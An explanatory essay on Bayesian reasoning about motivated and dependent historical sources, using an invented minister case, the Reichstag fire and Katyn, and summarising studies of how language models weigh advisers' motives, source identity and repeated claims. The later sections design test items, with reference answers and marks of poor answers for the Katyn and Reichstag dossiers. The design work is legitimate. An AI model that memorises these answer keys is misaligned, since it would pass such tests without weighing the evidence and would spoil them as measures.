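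Witnesses who share a motive may agree even without a common source. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, much of the general testimony about Iraqi weapons programmes came from the Iraqi opposition, which would probably have made the same claims whatever the facts. Tucker concludes that such testimony is useful mainly as evidence of the witnesses' interests. Suppose two exiles would each accuse a minister with probability 0.8 if he were guilty and 0.7 if he were not. Even if neither copied the other, their two accusations together multiply the odds of guilt by only about 1.3.

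### A model of speakers with motives

The figures for the denial and the accusation were guesses about how a motive affects what people say. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how to derive such figures from the motives themselves. In their model, a listener has to choose an action, such as convicting or acquitting a defendant. For each action *a*, *R*_L(*a*) is what the listener gains from it and *R*_S(*a*) is what the speaker gains. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the speaker cares about the listener. The value of an action to the speaker is:

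*λR*_L(*a*) + (1 − *λ*)*R*_S(*a*)

A speaker with *λ* = 0 is purely selfish, and one with *λ* = 1 cares only about the listener. The speaker imagines a naive listener who believes everything, works out what that listener would do after each possible statement *u*, and tends to pick the statement with the best result. In symbols, the probability of choosing *u* is proportional to:

exp(*β* × Σ [*λR*_L(*a*) + (1 − *λ*)*R*_S(*a*)] × *π*(*a* | *u*))

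Here *π*(*a* | *u*) is the chance that the naive listener takes action *a* after hearing *u*, Σ sums over all actions, and *β* sets how reliably the speaker picks the best statement.

The real listener is less naive and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the statement:

P(*R*_L | *u*) ∝ P(*R*_L) × Σ P(*u* | *R*_S, *R*_L, *λ*) P(*R*_S) P(*λ*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The sum now runs over every combination of incentives and intentions the speaker might have, so a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives can weight each combination by how likely it is.

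A simple trial shows how this produces a likelihood ratio. A juror gains 1 from a correct verdict and 0 from a wrong one, while the defendant gains 1 from acquittal and 0 from conviction. The naive juror acquits after a denial and convicts after a confession, and *β* is 10, as in Oktar and colleagues' simulations. If *λ* is 0, guilty defendants deny the charge as often as innocent ones, so a denial has a ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of guilt. If *λ* is 0.5, a guilty defendant values confessing and denying equally and denies half the time, so a denial has a ratio of about 0.5 and lowers the probability of guilt from 0.50 to 0.33. If *λ* is 1, guilty defendants almost always confess, so a denial nearly proves innocence.

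A listener can also learn about a speaker's motives from what the speaker says. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a related model in which the listener infers the speaker's bias and the facts at the same time. The model fit people's behaviour better when it included a speaker who foresees this inference. A propagandist with that foresight might admit a minor fault to look fair.

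To test their model, Oktar and colleagues asked 77 Americans to judge a credit card that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended. Participants trusted the advice less as the adviser's referral bonus rose from nothing to $1,000, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) extended the test to houses and medicines, with 626 people. The model's average predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.94 or more in every scenario. However, a crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence explained as much of the variation as the model did, so the second experiment is weak evidence that people reason as the model describes.

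A second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two by having speaker and listener gain together, for example by splitting the bonus. Bigger incentives then made people trust the advice more. The model's predictions again correlated with people's judgments, at 0.96, while the crude rule's correlations were negative. Historians meet the same situation when an officer reports his position to his own artillery. He badly wants the gunners to believe him, but he gains only if the report is true, so his interest is a reason to trust it.

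The model covers motives but leaves out honest mistakes. It also deals with speakers who make false claims, whereas the hostile newspaper might mislead by printing only the facts that hurt the minister. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues built a separate Bayesian model of such selective truth-telling. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the rational model.

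### The dispute over Bayesian history

Carrier argues that historians should use Bayes' rule openly. His example is the study of Jesus, where scholars apply the same criteria to the same texts and reach different conclusions about who he was. One criterion is that a detail is probably true if it embarrassed early Christians, since they would not have invented it. Jesus's cry from the cross, asking why God has forsaken him, seems to meet this criterion. But the cry quotes a psalm about a suffering man, and Mark drew on such psalms throughout his account of the crucifixion, so he had a literary reason to include it. A historian using Bayes' rule has to estimate how probable the passage would be if Mark had made it up, which the criterion does not require.

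Tucker argues instead in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004) that Bayesian reasoning best explains what historians already do, although they never calculate. The reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* found this account of everyday historical work powerful, but objected to the idea that philosophers understand the work better than historians who learned it through long apprenticeship. The political scientist Bennett argues more modestly in *A Seminal Achievement* (2022) that the method makes explicit the judgments researchers had to make anyway.

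Neil Godfrey (2024), in *The Folly of Bayesian Probability in "Doing History"*, accepts the rule for comparing rival hypotheses, but not for deciding whether a person existed or an event happened. Godfrey argues that historians know such things as facts, as with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, and that the odds against an event are irrelevant once it has happened. This confuses the chance of an event beforehand with its probability given the records. If the odds against an event are a million to one, and the surviving records are a hundred million times more probable if it happened than if it did not, the odds that it happened are a hundred to one in favour. The records of Pearl Harbor are so extensive that nobody needs the calculation, but Godfrey's objection has little force where the sources conflict.

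The inputs are harder to defend. The historian Daniel Gullotta, quoted in Vridar's *How Bayes Theorem Proves the Resurrection* (2017), finds it telling that scholars have used the same theorem to prove that Jesus rose from the dead and that he never existed. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, in *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, notes that nobody disputes the theorem itself, only whether its users know the probabilities that go into it. Critics usually question the starting probability, or prior. Carrier replies that background knowledge constrains it, so a historian can't insert just any number. That helps only where scholars agree on the relevant background. They may disagree, for example, about whether to treat the minister as one of all ministers, few of whom order killings, or as one of those whose critics have been murdered.

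A historian can avoid part of this problem by reporting the likelihood ratio separately. The evidence from the burned archive multiplies the odds by 1.65, and readers can apply that to their own prior. People with very different priors may also reach similar conclusions if the evidence is strong enough, as Wallach found in a study of archaeologists that Carrier quotes.

Vague hypotheses can also lead to mistakes. In a 2016 review, which Carrier discusses, Tucker suggested that scholars disagree about Jesus partly because they mean different things by the name. "The minister is innocent" also covers several stories. The subordinate might accuse the minister with probability 0.5 if he acted alone, but with probability 0.2 if a rival gave the order and promised him protection. The figure of 0.4 is right only if the first story is twice as probable as the second. Splitting a hypothesis up also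 prevents another mistake, which Carrier illustrates with the death of Alexander the Great. If murder has a probability of 0.3 and each natural cause has a probability of 0.05, murder is the most likely single cause, but Alexander probably died naturally.

The objection about dependence is the most serious, because often nobody can say how much one source depends on another. Tucker complained that the Gospels that agree do not seem independent, and that the independent evidence does not seem to agree. *The Bayesian Foundations of Iterative Research in Qualitative Social Science* (Fairfield and Charman, 2018) shows that, in principle, entering the same fact twice changes nothing, because "X and X" is logically the same as "X". But this helps only if the researcher has recognised the copy. When the connection is uncertain, the best available answer is to calculate the result for both full dependence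 and full independence.

The same approach works for the other inputs. Carrier recommends choosing figures that are certainly too high or too low, so that the conclusion becomes "this probability or less". In the intact archive, for example, someone defending the minister could grant the accusation a ratio of 4 instead of 2, and from even odds the probability of guilt would still be only 0.41. A sensitivity check varies one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. With the burned archive, where the original answer was 0.62, it gives these results:

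| Input | Range tried | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt before any evidence | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.29 to 0.87 |
| Chance that the subordinate would accuse an innocent minister | 0.7 to 0.2 | 0.49 to 0.77 |
| Likelihood ratio of each newspaper | 1 to 2 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Likelihood ratio of the denial | 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| Chance that a guilty minister's order was on paper | 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.60 to 0.64 |

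Settling arguments about the denial or the paperwork would not change the answer much. Historians would do better to look for the subordinate's first statement to the police, or to find out whether the newspapers had their own sources. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, defend the method on similar grounds. They concede that nobody can specify the probabilities unambiguously, but argue that trying to do so shows exactly where scholars disagree. The method can also show that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Here, moving every input in the table except the newspapers to its extreme at once can give a probability of guilt as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.94.

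### Errors the arithmetic exposes

Whatever probabilities a person assigns, it is a mistake to count both finding an order and failing to find one as evidence of guilt. If finding it would raise the probability of guilt, not finding it must lower that probability, if only slightly. Someone who thinks the order is missing because of a cover-up needs separate evidence, such as signs that the minister's staff started the fire. If such signs were twice as likely with a guilty minister as with an innocent one, they would raise the probability of guilt from 0.62 to 0.77.

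Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable than the bare claim it contains. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball gave German intelligence a detailed account of mobile weapons laboratories, and Tucker notes that officials believed it partly because it was so detailed. Yet whatever the defector said, it could not be more probable that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories than that it had any weapons programme. The details would have been valuable if a second, independent witness had supplied the same ones.

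Counting a copy as a new witness always exaggerates the support the original gave, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio. A grader can also check whether a model's figures are consistent. For example, if the model starts from even odds and treats the evidence as twice as probable if the minister is guilty than if he is innocent, the probability of guilt should be 0.67, so an answer of 0.9 is inconsistent with its other figures.

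Researchers can check this with two dossiers that differ only in whether the ministry's archive burned, without agreeing on the right probability for either. If the ministry sometimes put such orders in writing, the lack of a written order should be stronger evidence in the minister's favor when the archive is intact. A model that gives both dossiers the same probability has not accounted for the fire.

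## Two disputes turned into test questions: the Reichstag fire and Katyn

The minister's case is convenient because whoever invents it also decides what is true. To test a model on a real dispute, someone has to choose which documents it sees and work out what a good answer would be. The Reichstag fire and Katyn show what that involves. Historians still disagree about who burned the German parliament in 1933. Governments argued for almost fifty years about who shot thousands of Polish officers in 1940, until Moscow released its files.

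### What both sides accept about the Reichstag fire

Shortly after nine on the evening of 27 February 1933, passers-by heard glass break at the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin, and saw flames inside. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks and an election was six days away. At 9.27 police caught Marinus van der Lubbe, a 24-year-old Dutch stonemason and former Communist, in the building. He said he had started the fire as a protest. The fire destroyed the debating chamber. The next day the government suspended civil liberties by decree. The police and the SA, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents.

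Benjamin Carter Hett's *Spies and the burning Reichstag* (2014) lists three explanations for the fire: a Communist rising, a Nazi conspiracy to justify the decree, or van der Lubbe acting alone, as he claimed. The court in Leipzig tried van der Lubbe with four Communists and acquitted the four, but still insisted that the fire was a Communist plot (German History in Documents and Images, *Before the Reich Court in Leipzig*). The government guillotined van der Lubbe in January 1934 under a law it had passed after the fire. Historians have long since dropped the Communist explanation and argue about the other two.

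### The sources and their interests

Van der Lubbe always said he had acted alone. He gained nothing from this claim except credit for the protest, though a man shielding comrades might have said the same. When police walked him through the building with a stopwatch, his account fitted the times. He had also tried to burn other public buildings two days earlier. This makes his motive believable, but those attempts were amateurish and failed, which makes his success at the Reichstag harder to explain. Even if he was honest about seeing nobody else, he might not have known whether someone had prepared the chamber before he arrived.

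Van der Lubbe seemed dazed at his trial, and some people suspected that the Nazis had drugged him. In 2023 forensic scientists identified his remains in Leipzig and found no evidence of drugs, according to a Dutch newspaper report translated by Fousesquawk (2023). This is only weak evidence that he wasn't drugged, because a drug might well have left no trace after 89 years in a grave.

The Nazi leaders had an obvious interest in blaming the Communists, and the detectives worked for them. Walter Zirpins, who questioned van der Lubbe, wrote in his final report that the Dutchman had undoubtedly committed the crime by himself, but added that Communist leaders had ordered it. Tobias (1964) quotes some of his evidence for the second claim. Two witnesses had seen a Russian hand banknotes to two Dutchmen in Berlin on 17 February. Van der Lubbe said he had arrived only on the 18th, so Zirpins suggested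 that the two men had come to prepare the way for him. Later writers have been able to quote the report for opposite purposes.

Communist exiles in Paris answered with propaganda of their own. Within months Willi Münzenberg, who ran their campaign, published the *Brown Book*, which claimed that an SA squad had entered the Reichstag through a tunnel from Hermann Göring's official residence and left van der Lubbe to take the blame. Its main evidence was a memorandum falsely attributed to Ernst Oberfohren, a conservative politician allied with the Nazis. The German historian Udo Grashoff attributes it to a Communist author who drew on Oberfohren's ideas, and points out that it shows only that somebody believed the Nazis were guilty. The *Brown Book* also tried to link van der Lubbe to the homosexual head of the SA. It quoted a friend who had often shared a bed with van der Lubbe, but omitted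 the friend's next remark, that he had never noticed any homosexual tendencies in him.

Reviewing Tobias's book in The Spectator (1963), the historian Alan Bullock recalled that people who knew or suspected that Communists had fabricated the documents still did not doubt the case against the Nazis. A reader who discovers a forgery should use the remaining evidence to re-estimate how probable the conclusion is, though the probability may still be high.

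After 1945 the detectives said they had always believed in a single culprit and had bravely told their Nazi superiors so. Hett, in *What Really Caused the Reichstag Fire* (History News Network), compares this with the files from 1933, in which the same men hunt for Communist accomplices and fabricate evidence against them. They had strong reasons to make their past look better. Zirpins had gone on to run the criminal police in Lodz, including its Jewish ghetto, and his colleague Helmut Heisig had deported Jews to the camps. Evans, in *The Conspiracists* (2014), replies that West Germany rarely prosecuted such men and that it was too late to charge anyone over the fire. But the detectives also had careers and reputations to protect.

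The witnesses for a Nazi plot are no more reliable. Hans Bernd Gisevius, another official of the Berlin political police, testified at Nuremberg in 1946 that ten SA men had set the fire. He named Karl Ernst, who had an alibi, and Hans Georg Gewehr, whom he believed to be dead. Gewehr was alive and won a lawsuit against him. Rudolf Diels, the first head of the Gestapo, changed his account over the years, so both sides can cite him. Franz Halder, a former army chief of staff, swore that he had heard Göring boast in 1942 of burning the Reichstag. Göring denied it, and he was vain enough that the boast, if he made it, could have been false.

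The most recently published testimony comes from Hans-Martin Lennings, a former SA man whose 1955 affidavit appeared in German newspapers in 2019. According to DW's *New report casts doubt on Reichstag fire* (2019), Lennings said that he and his comrades drove van der Lubbe to the Reichstag and found smoke already drifting through the rooms. A court in Hanover confirmed that the affidavit was authentic, according to The Local's *Ex-Nazi testimony casts 'fresh doubt' on 1933 Reichstag blaze* (2019), but this establishes only that Lennings made the statement, not that it was true.

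Lennings's account fits badly with the earliest evidence. At about 9.03 a theology student who disliked the new government heard glass break and saw a man with a burning object outside a first-floor window. Van der Lubbe would hardly have needed to break in if the SA had just delivered him. Lennings also remembered a man who had trouble walking, according to junge Welt (2023), whereas van der Lubbe described running through the building. By 1955 Gisevius's story had been public for nine years, so Lennings could have borrowed from it.

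### Tobias, Evans and Hett

Until 1959 most historians blamed the Nazis. Then Fritz Tobias, an official in Lower Saxony's interior ministry, argued in the magazine *Der Spiegel* that van der Lubbe had acted alone, and he repeated the argument in a long book three years later. Bullock and A. J. P. Taylor changed their minds. In 1964 Hans Mommsen of the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich endorsed the argument, and most specialists have accepted it since.

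Evans's best evidence is the behaviour of the Nazi leaders. A British reporter found them in a panic at the fire. Ernst Hanfstaengl, a friend of Hitler's who later broke with him, remembered telephoning Goebbels with the news and having trouble convincing him that it was not a joke. Goebbels's diary records his part in organising the pogrom of 1938 but no plan to burn the Reichstag. When the Nazis faked a Polish attack at Gleiwitz in 1939, they left bodies in Polish uniforms, but they planted nothing in the Reichstag to incriminate the Communists.

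All this is strong evidence against a plot by Hitler and Goebbels, but much weaker evidence against a plot by a small group of Berlin SA men, which is what Hett proposes. Grashoff also thinks it unlikely that Hitler or Goebbels knew, but does not rule out Göring.

The theory that an SA squad set the fire faces separate objections. Evans points out that steam pipes filled the tunnel and that locked doors blocked its far end. The night porter, who sat directly above the tunnel's iron floor, testified that he had heard no boots, but the Gestapo had summoned him the day before. Hett's link between van der Lubbe and the SA is also weak, because it depends on two men van der Lubbe met a few days before the fire. One was a police agent and the other may have been, but neither belonged to the SA.

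The dispute depends mainly on how fast the chamber burned. At about 9.22 a police lieutenant looked in, saw steady flames above the speaker's platform, and thought the fire brigade could save the room. Shortly afterwards the building inspector counted twenty to twenty-five small fires on the benches. Within minutes the whole chamber was alight. Hett argues that one man with firelighters could not have done this in under twenty minutes, and nearly all the fire experts who have studied the case agree that it took a liquid accelerant. Tobias discounted the experts of 1933 because they knew that the prosecution needed accomplices, but most later experts reached the same view without that pressure. The journalist Sven Felix Kellerhoff suggests that decades of wax and cleaning fluid gave off flammable gas, but a fire expert promptly disputed this.

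Tobias also argued from silence, citing the investigators' failure to find traces of flammable liquid. In a second article for History News Network, *Are Historians Too Credulous of the Single Culprit Explanation of the Reichstag Fire?*, Hett replies that the chemist August Brüning had tested carpet from a different room. Tobias owned but never published a 1956 letter in which Brüning recalled telling the investigators that someone had carefully prepared the fire with a liquid accelerant. Grashoff also notes that any petroleum in the chamber would have burned completely. The missing traces therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Chemists did find traces of a self-igniting mixture that the SA had used on opponents' election posters, though Grashoff does not regard this as proof of arson by the SA.

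Tobias was an interested witness himself. In the preface to his English edition, he describes a private inquiry that he found time for after 1953, but in a 1963 memorandum to his superiors he wrote that he had begun in 1951 or 1952, with official orders or approval. The inquiry's first aim was to defend Zirpins, by then a senior policeman in Lower Saxony. *This Story Is about Something Fundamental* (Hett, 2015) argues that former Nazis developed the single-culprit account, while accounts of Nazi guilt came almost entirely from resisters and victims. In 2021 Lower Saxony's own criminal police published a biography of Zirpins, which concludes that he was a convinced Nazi who invented evidence to frame Communists.

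Hett goes further and accuses Tobias of blackmailing the director of the Munich institute over his Nazi past. In *The Reichstag Fire and the Politics of History*, Nathans (2017) largely sides with Hett but finds proof only that Tobias considered blackmail. In *Mythos Erpressung* ("The Blackmail Myth"), Lutz Kreller (2024) rejects the blackmail accusation.

Hett sums up the weakness of the single-culprit case by saying that Evans relies on Tobias, who relied on Zirpins. This is partly unfair, because the confession, Hanfstaengl's memoir and Goebbels's diary do not depend on Zirpins. The evidence published since 2015 has made the witnesses for a single culprit less credible, but it does little to show that SA men were in the building.

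### Katyn and the propagandist who was right

In September 1939 the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland and took thousands of Polish officers prisoner. It held about 15,000 prisoners in three camps, and in the spring of 1940 almost all of them stopped writing home. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the Soviets and Poland became allies, and Polish officials repeatedly asked where the men were. Stalin suggested that they might have escaped to Manchuria.

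On 13 April 1943 German radio announced the discovery of mass graves in the Katyn forest near Smolensk and blamed the Soviet secret police, the NKVD. Germany brought in foreign forensic experts, mostly from countries it occupied or was allied with. They dated the killings to the spring of 1940, partly because none of the papers on the bodies had later dates. The Red Army retook Smolensk that September, and the secret police worked at the site for months before a Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko arrived. The commission's official title already named the "German-Fascist invaders" as the killers. In January 1944 it reported that Germans had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941, and it produced papers from the graves dated as late as June 1941.

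The Soviet government admitted in April 1990 that the NKVD was responsible. In October 1992 Russia gave Poland the central documents, including the leadership's decision of 5 March 1940 to shoot the prisoners, with Stalin's signature on the proposal. In a 1959 note, the head of the KGB put the dead at 21,857 across several sites and recommended destroying their personal files. Nathans cites Katyn as a leading example of why historians of dictatorships have to draw inferences from incomplete evidence.

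A reader in 1943 who assumed that propaganda is false would have wrongly cleared the Soviet government of the Katyn killings. The rule gives no answer when applied to both sides, because Burdenko's report was propaganda too. The Nazis' record would not have helped either, since they had falsely blamed Communists for the Reichstag fire ten years earlier. Goebbels wanted to split the Allies, and he succeeded when Moscow broke off relations with the Polish government-in-exile within two weeks of the German announcement. That motive explains why Germany publicised the graves, but not who killed the victims, because Goebbels would have had it whoever the killers were. A true story also served him better than an invented one. His campaign correctly named the Soviets as the killers, but it exaggerated the number of bodies at Katyn and blamed a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist.

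Facts that neither propagandist controlled are more useful. In 1943 Moscow claimed that the prisoners had been working near Smolensk when the Germans captured them in the summer of 1941. If so, Soviet officials could have told the Poles this that autumn without incriminating themselves, but they never did. Suppose the probability of this silence was 0.9 if the Soviets were guilty and 0.15 if they were innocent. The likelihood ratio is then 6. If the end of the prisoners' letters adds a ratio of 3, even odds become 18 to 1, a probability of about 0.95 that the Soviets were guilty. These figures are guesses, but the calculation does not use anything Goebbels said as evidence.

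### From dispute to test item

A dossier needs a closing date, and every document in it must have been available, not just written, by then. Brüning wrote his letter in 1956, but researchers could read it in Tobias's papers only after the archive opened them in 2017. The order to shoot the Polish prisoners was secret for 52 years. The compiler should also leave out other people's verdicts. In a dispatch of May 1943, Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government-in-exile, concluded from much of the same evidence that the Soviets were probably guilty. A model that had his dispatch could copy his reasoning.

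Katyn makes a useful pair of dossiers, because the event is the same and only the evidence changes.

| | Closed in February 1944 | Closed at the end of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | German announcement, foreign experts' report, Burdenko's report, Polish notes of talks with Stalin, prisoners' last letters | The same, plus the Soviet admission, the 1940 decision and the 1959 note |
| Main difficulty | Each government had controlled the graves and wanted to blame the other | Checking that the files are genuine and agree with the older evidence |
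| Reference answer | Soviet guilt clearly more probable, at roughly 0.80 to 0.97 | Soviet guilt above 0.99 |
| Marks of a poor answer | Even odds because both sides lied, or near-certainty without evidence from the dossier | Continued neutrality, or placing all 21,857 deaths at Katyn |

A model that gives 0.999 on the earlier dossier is historically correct, but its answer probably relies on the later files. The reference answer should therefore reflect only what the documents in that dossier support, even when its author knows more.

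Testers can start by asking who wrote each document and end by asking for a probability. They should ask the questions one at a time, so that a later question cannot give away an earlier answer. They should also ask the last question without the others in a separate run, to find out whether the earlier questions improved the model's judgement.

| Question | Good answer on the Reichstag fire | Good answer on Katyn in 1944 |
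|---|---|---|
| Who made the document, and how did they know? | Lennings was recalling a night 22 years earlier | Burdenko examined graves that the secret police had held for months |
| What did the author stand to gain? | Zirpins needed a respectable past | Goebbels wanted to split the Allies |
| Which documents share an origin? | Tobias's picture of honest detectives came from the detectives | The German broadcasts and the experts' report both depended on German control of the site |
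| What is missing, and why? | Petroleum, which would have burned away | Soviet records of the camps, which Moscow kept secret |
| How far should one document move the odds? | Hardly at all for the drug test of 2023 | Further for Stalin's replies than for either government's report |
| How probable is each explanation? | Separate figures for a lone arsonist, a few SA men, a plot by Nazi leaders, and anything else | Separate figures for Soviet and German guilt |

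The last row matters most for the Reichstag fire. If the only choices are "van der Lubbe" and "the Nazis", a model can dismiss the possibility that an SA squad set the fire because Goebbels's diary doesn't mention Nazi involvement, even though he may have known nothing about the squad. The probabilities should add up to 1.

The reference answer for the Reichstag fire can list points that both camps would have to accept, such as that Zirpins's report makes two separate claims or that the Oberfohren memorandum is not genuine, but it cannot give a single correct probability. A poor answer blames the Nazis because they benefited, or treats Tobias's hidden commission as proof that SA men lit the fire. It might also count Tobias, Mommsen and Evans as three separate investigations, or mistake a legal decision for a historical one. DW's *Legal Ruling* (2008) reported that Germany's federal prosecutor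 had overturned van der Lubbe's conviction, but the decision was based on a law against Nazi injustice, so it is not evidence that he was innocent.

### Three kinds of item

Records that emerged later settled the dispute over Katyn. With enough disputes like this, researchers can measure a model's accuracy and calibration against something other than expert opinion. But the selection of disputes can be skewed, because fallen regimes tend to leave the fullest records of their misdeeds. A model that always believed the accuser could then score well without weighing the evidence. A fair set also needs cases in which the records cleared the accused, such as the Dreyfus affair. A French court convicted Dreyfus, an army officer, of spying for Germany in 1894, and the German attaché's papers, published in 1930, confirmed that the spy was someone else.

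Other disputes end because historians come to agree, as they did about the Donation of Constantine. Test questions based on these disputes show whether a model reaches the experts' conclusion, but they cannot reveal an error that the experts share. In a test written in 1958, the answer key would have listed the Nazis as the Reichstag arsonists. By 1970, it would have listed van der Lubbe alone. Taylor noted in his introduction to Tobias's book that it contained no new evidence, only a fresh look at the old. A model that interpreted the documents the same way both times could therefore have passed one test and failed the other.

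Testers cannot use a dispute that is still open, like the Reichstag fire, to measure accuracy or calibration. They can use it to check whether a model applies one standard to both sides, for example by treating Gisevius's late and self-serving testimony as warily as the detectives'. They can also use paired dossiers here, like those with the burned and intact archives. If they add Brüning's letter, the model should consider an accelerant somewhat more probable.

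## Controlled experiments with invented sources

Nearly every model has been trained on accounts of the Reichstag fire and Katyn, and nobody can rerun either event with a different witness. Researchers avoid both problems by inventing the facts and the people who report them. A model can't have learned the budget of an invented agency in training, so its answer has to come from the documents or from a guess. The experimenter can also change one feature at a time, such as who is speaking or what the speaker earns, and attribute any change in the answer to that feature.

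In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models to judge claims about invented people. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims. With reports, they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rate, so they had no other way of telling which were true. This control makes the test less realistic. Invented documents are usually short and tidy, and a model may suspect that they are invented, as Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) occasionally found in *The SMeL Test*.

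### Speakers with stated motives

Wu and colleagues tested whether AI models discount advice from people with a stake in the outcome as much as the rational model of speakers with motives implies. In their first experiment, two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player then saw a number from the first, labelled either as advice or as an answer the second player had spied. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. Historians rely on the same distinction when they trust a private diary over a press statement. But when the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved about 35%.

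In the second experiment, models did the task that Oktar and colleagues had given people, judging credit cards and other products on the word of advisers with different bonuses. Each model rated the product under sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each bonus was. Wu and colleagues fed these trust and bonus ratings into the rational model to calculate how the product ratings should vary, then correlated the results with the actual product ratings. A high correlation therefore shows that an AI model's judgments are consistent with one another, not that they are correct.

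| Model (2024 to early 2025) | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.326 | 0.643 |
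| Gemma 3 4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

Surprisingly, the models that write out long reasoning before they answer (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the large models that do not. DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different results, a correlation of 0.793 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.141 when it advised a user who had received one.

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues used the sponsored segments of 300 real YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B fell to between −0.011 and 0.190, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Adding a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.029 and 0.312, a significant improvement in eight of twelve cases. Even with that sentence, the fit was generally worse for the longest transcripts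 than for the shortest.

Differences in design probably explain part of the fall. In the second experiment a model rated all sixteen advisers in one conversation, where the contrast between no bonus and $1,000 was obvious, but it saw each video separately. The YouTubers were also all being paid, so their motives varied less, and a narrower range lowers correlations. Still, the effect of one added sentence suggests that models often ignore a speaker's motives until somebody mentions them. A test that asks a model what each author stood to gain before asking for its verdict could therefore improve the verdict it is meant to measure.

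### Governments, newspapers and strangers

The dossier for a historical dispute may identify who wrote each document but not what the author wanted. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what models do with only the source's identity. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, such as two nationalities for the same person, and attributed the facts to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals. The 13 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

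The measure is the change in a model's answer when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to answer A when choosing between A and B. If that probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65 once the model sees that a newspaper supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference for the newspaper is 0.15. Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

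The overall ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave the same preference more strongly, but they significantly reversed it in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model's answer about a source's credibility is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will use that source.

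Preferring the government is sensible for the facts in this study, since a civil registry has no reason to lie about a date of birth, but it is a poor rule when the government is the accused. In the invented case of the murdered critic, the rule would rank the ministry's denial above the newspaper, and the newspaper above the subordinate, without considering what each stood to gain. In 1944 it would have ranked Burdenko's official report above the prisoners' letters home, although the sudden end of those letters was better evidence. Schuster and colleagues warn that institutions can be captured and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than official accounts. Their experiment never made the government a party to the dispute, so it does not show whether the models would still prefer the government in such cases.

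The researchers also offered a third answer, that the question could not be answered. Nine of the 13 models gave this answer an average probability of about 12% or less when they saw the sources. The other four (three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B) gave it between 40% and 56%. Naming the sources made little difference to most models, so weak sources were mostly not the reason some models abstained.

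### The same claim, several times

Schuster and colleagues then gave models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, and varied how often the users' claim appeared. When two users made the claim in two identical tables, the models' preferences shifted towards the users by an average of 34 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking in every model. The shift was only 6 points when one table named both users, but 30 points when a single user's table appeared twice. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of supporters.

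An instruction to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to answer a dossier with a repeated table as the original model had answered it without the repeat. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source was set against an unattributed claim, and kept 73% of the original preference for the government. Because the method preserves the model's existing preferences, a model that trusts governments too much would continue to do so. The training data repeated only identical tables, and the study does not test whether the model still gives proper weight to a second, independent witness.

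Metales and colleagues looked more closely at what counts as repetition. They showed their four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by reports from invented news outlets, and recorded the share each model accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
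| Three copies from one outlet | 0.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Three copies, with a note that they have one source | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Three reports in different words | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three reports in different words, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

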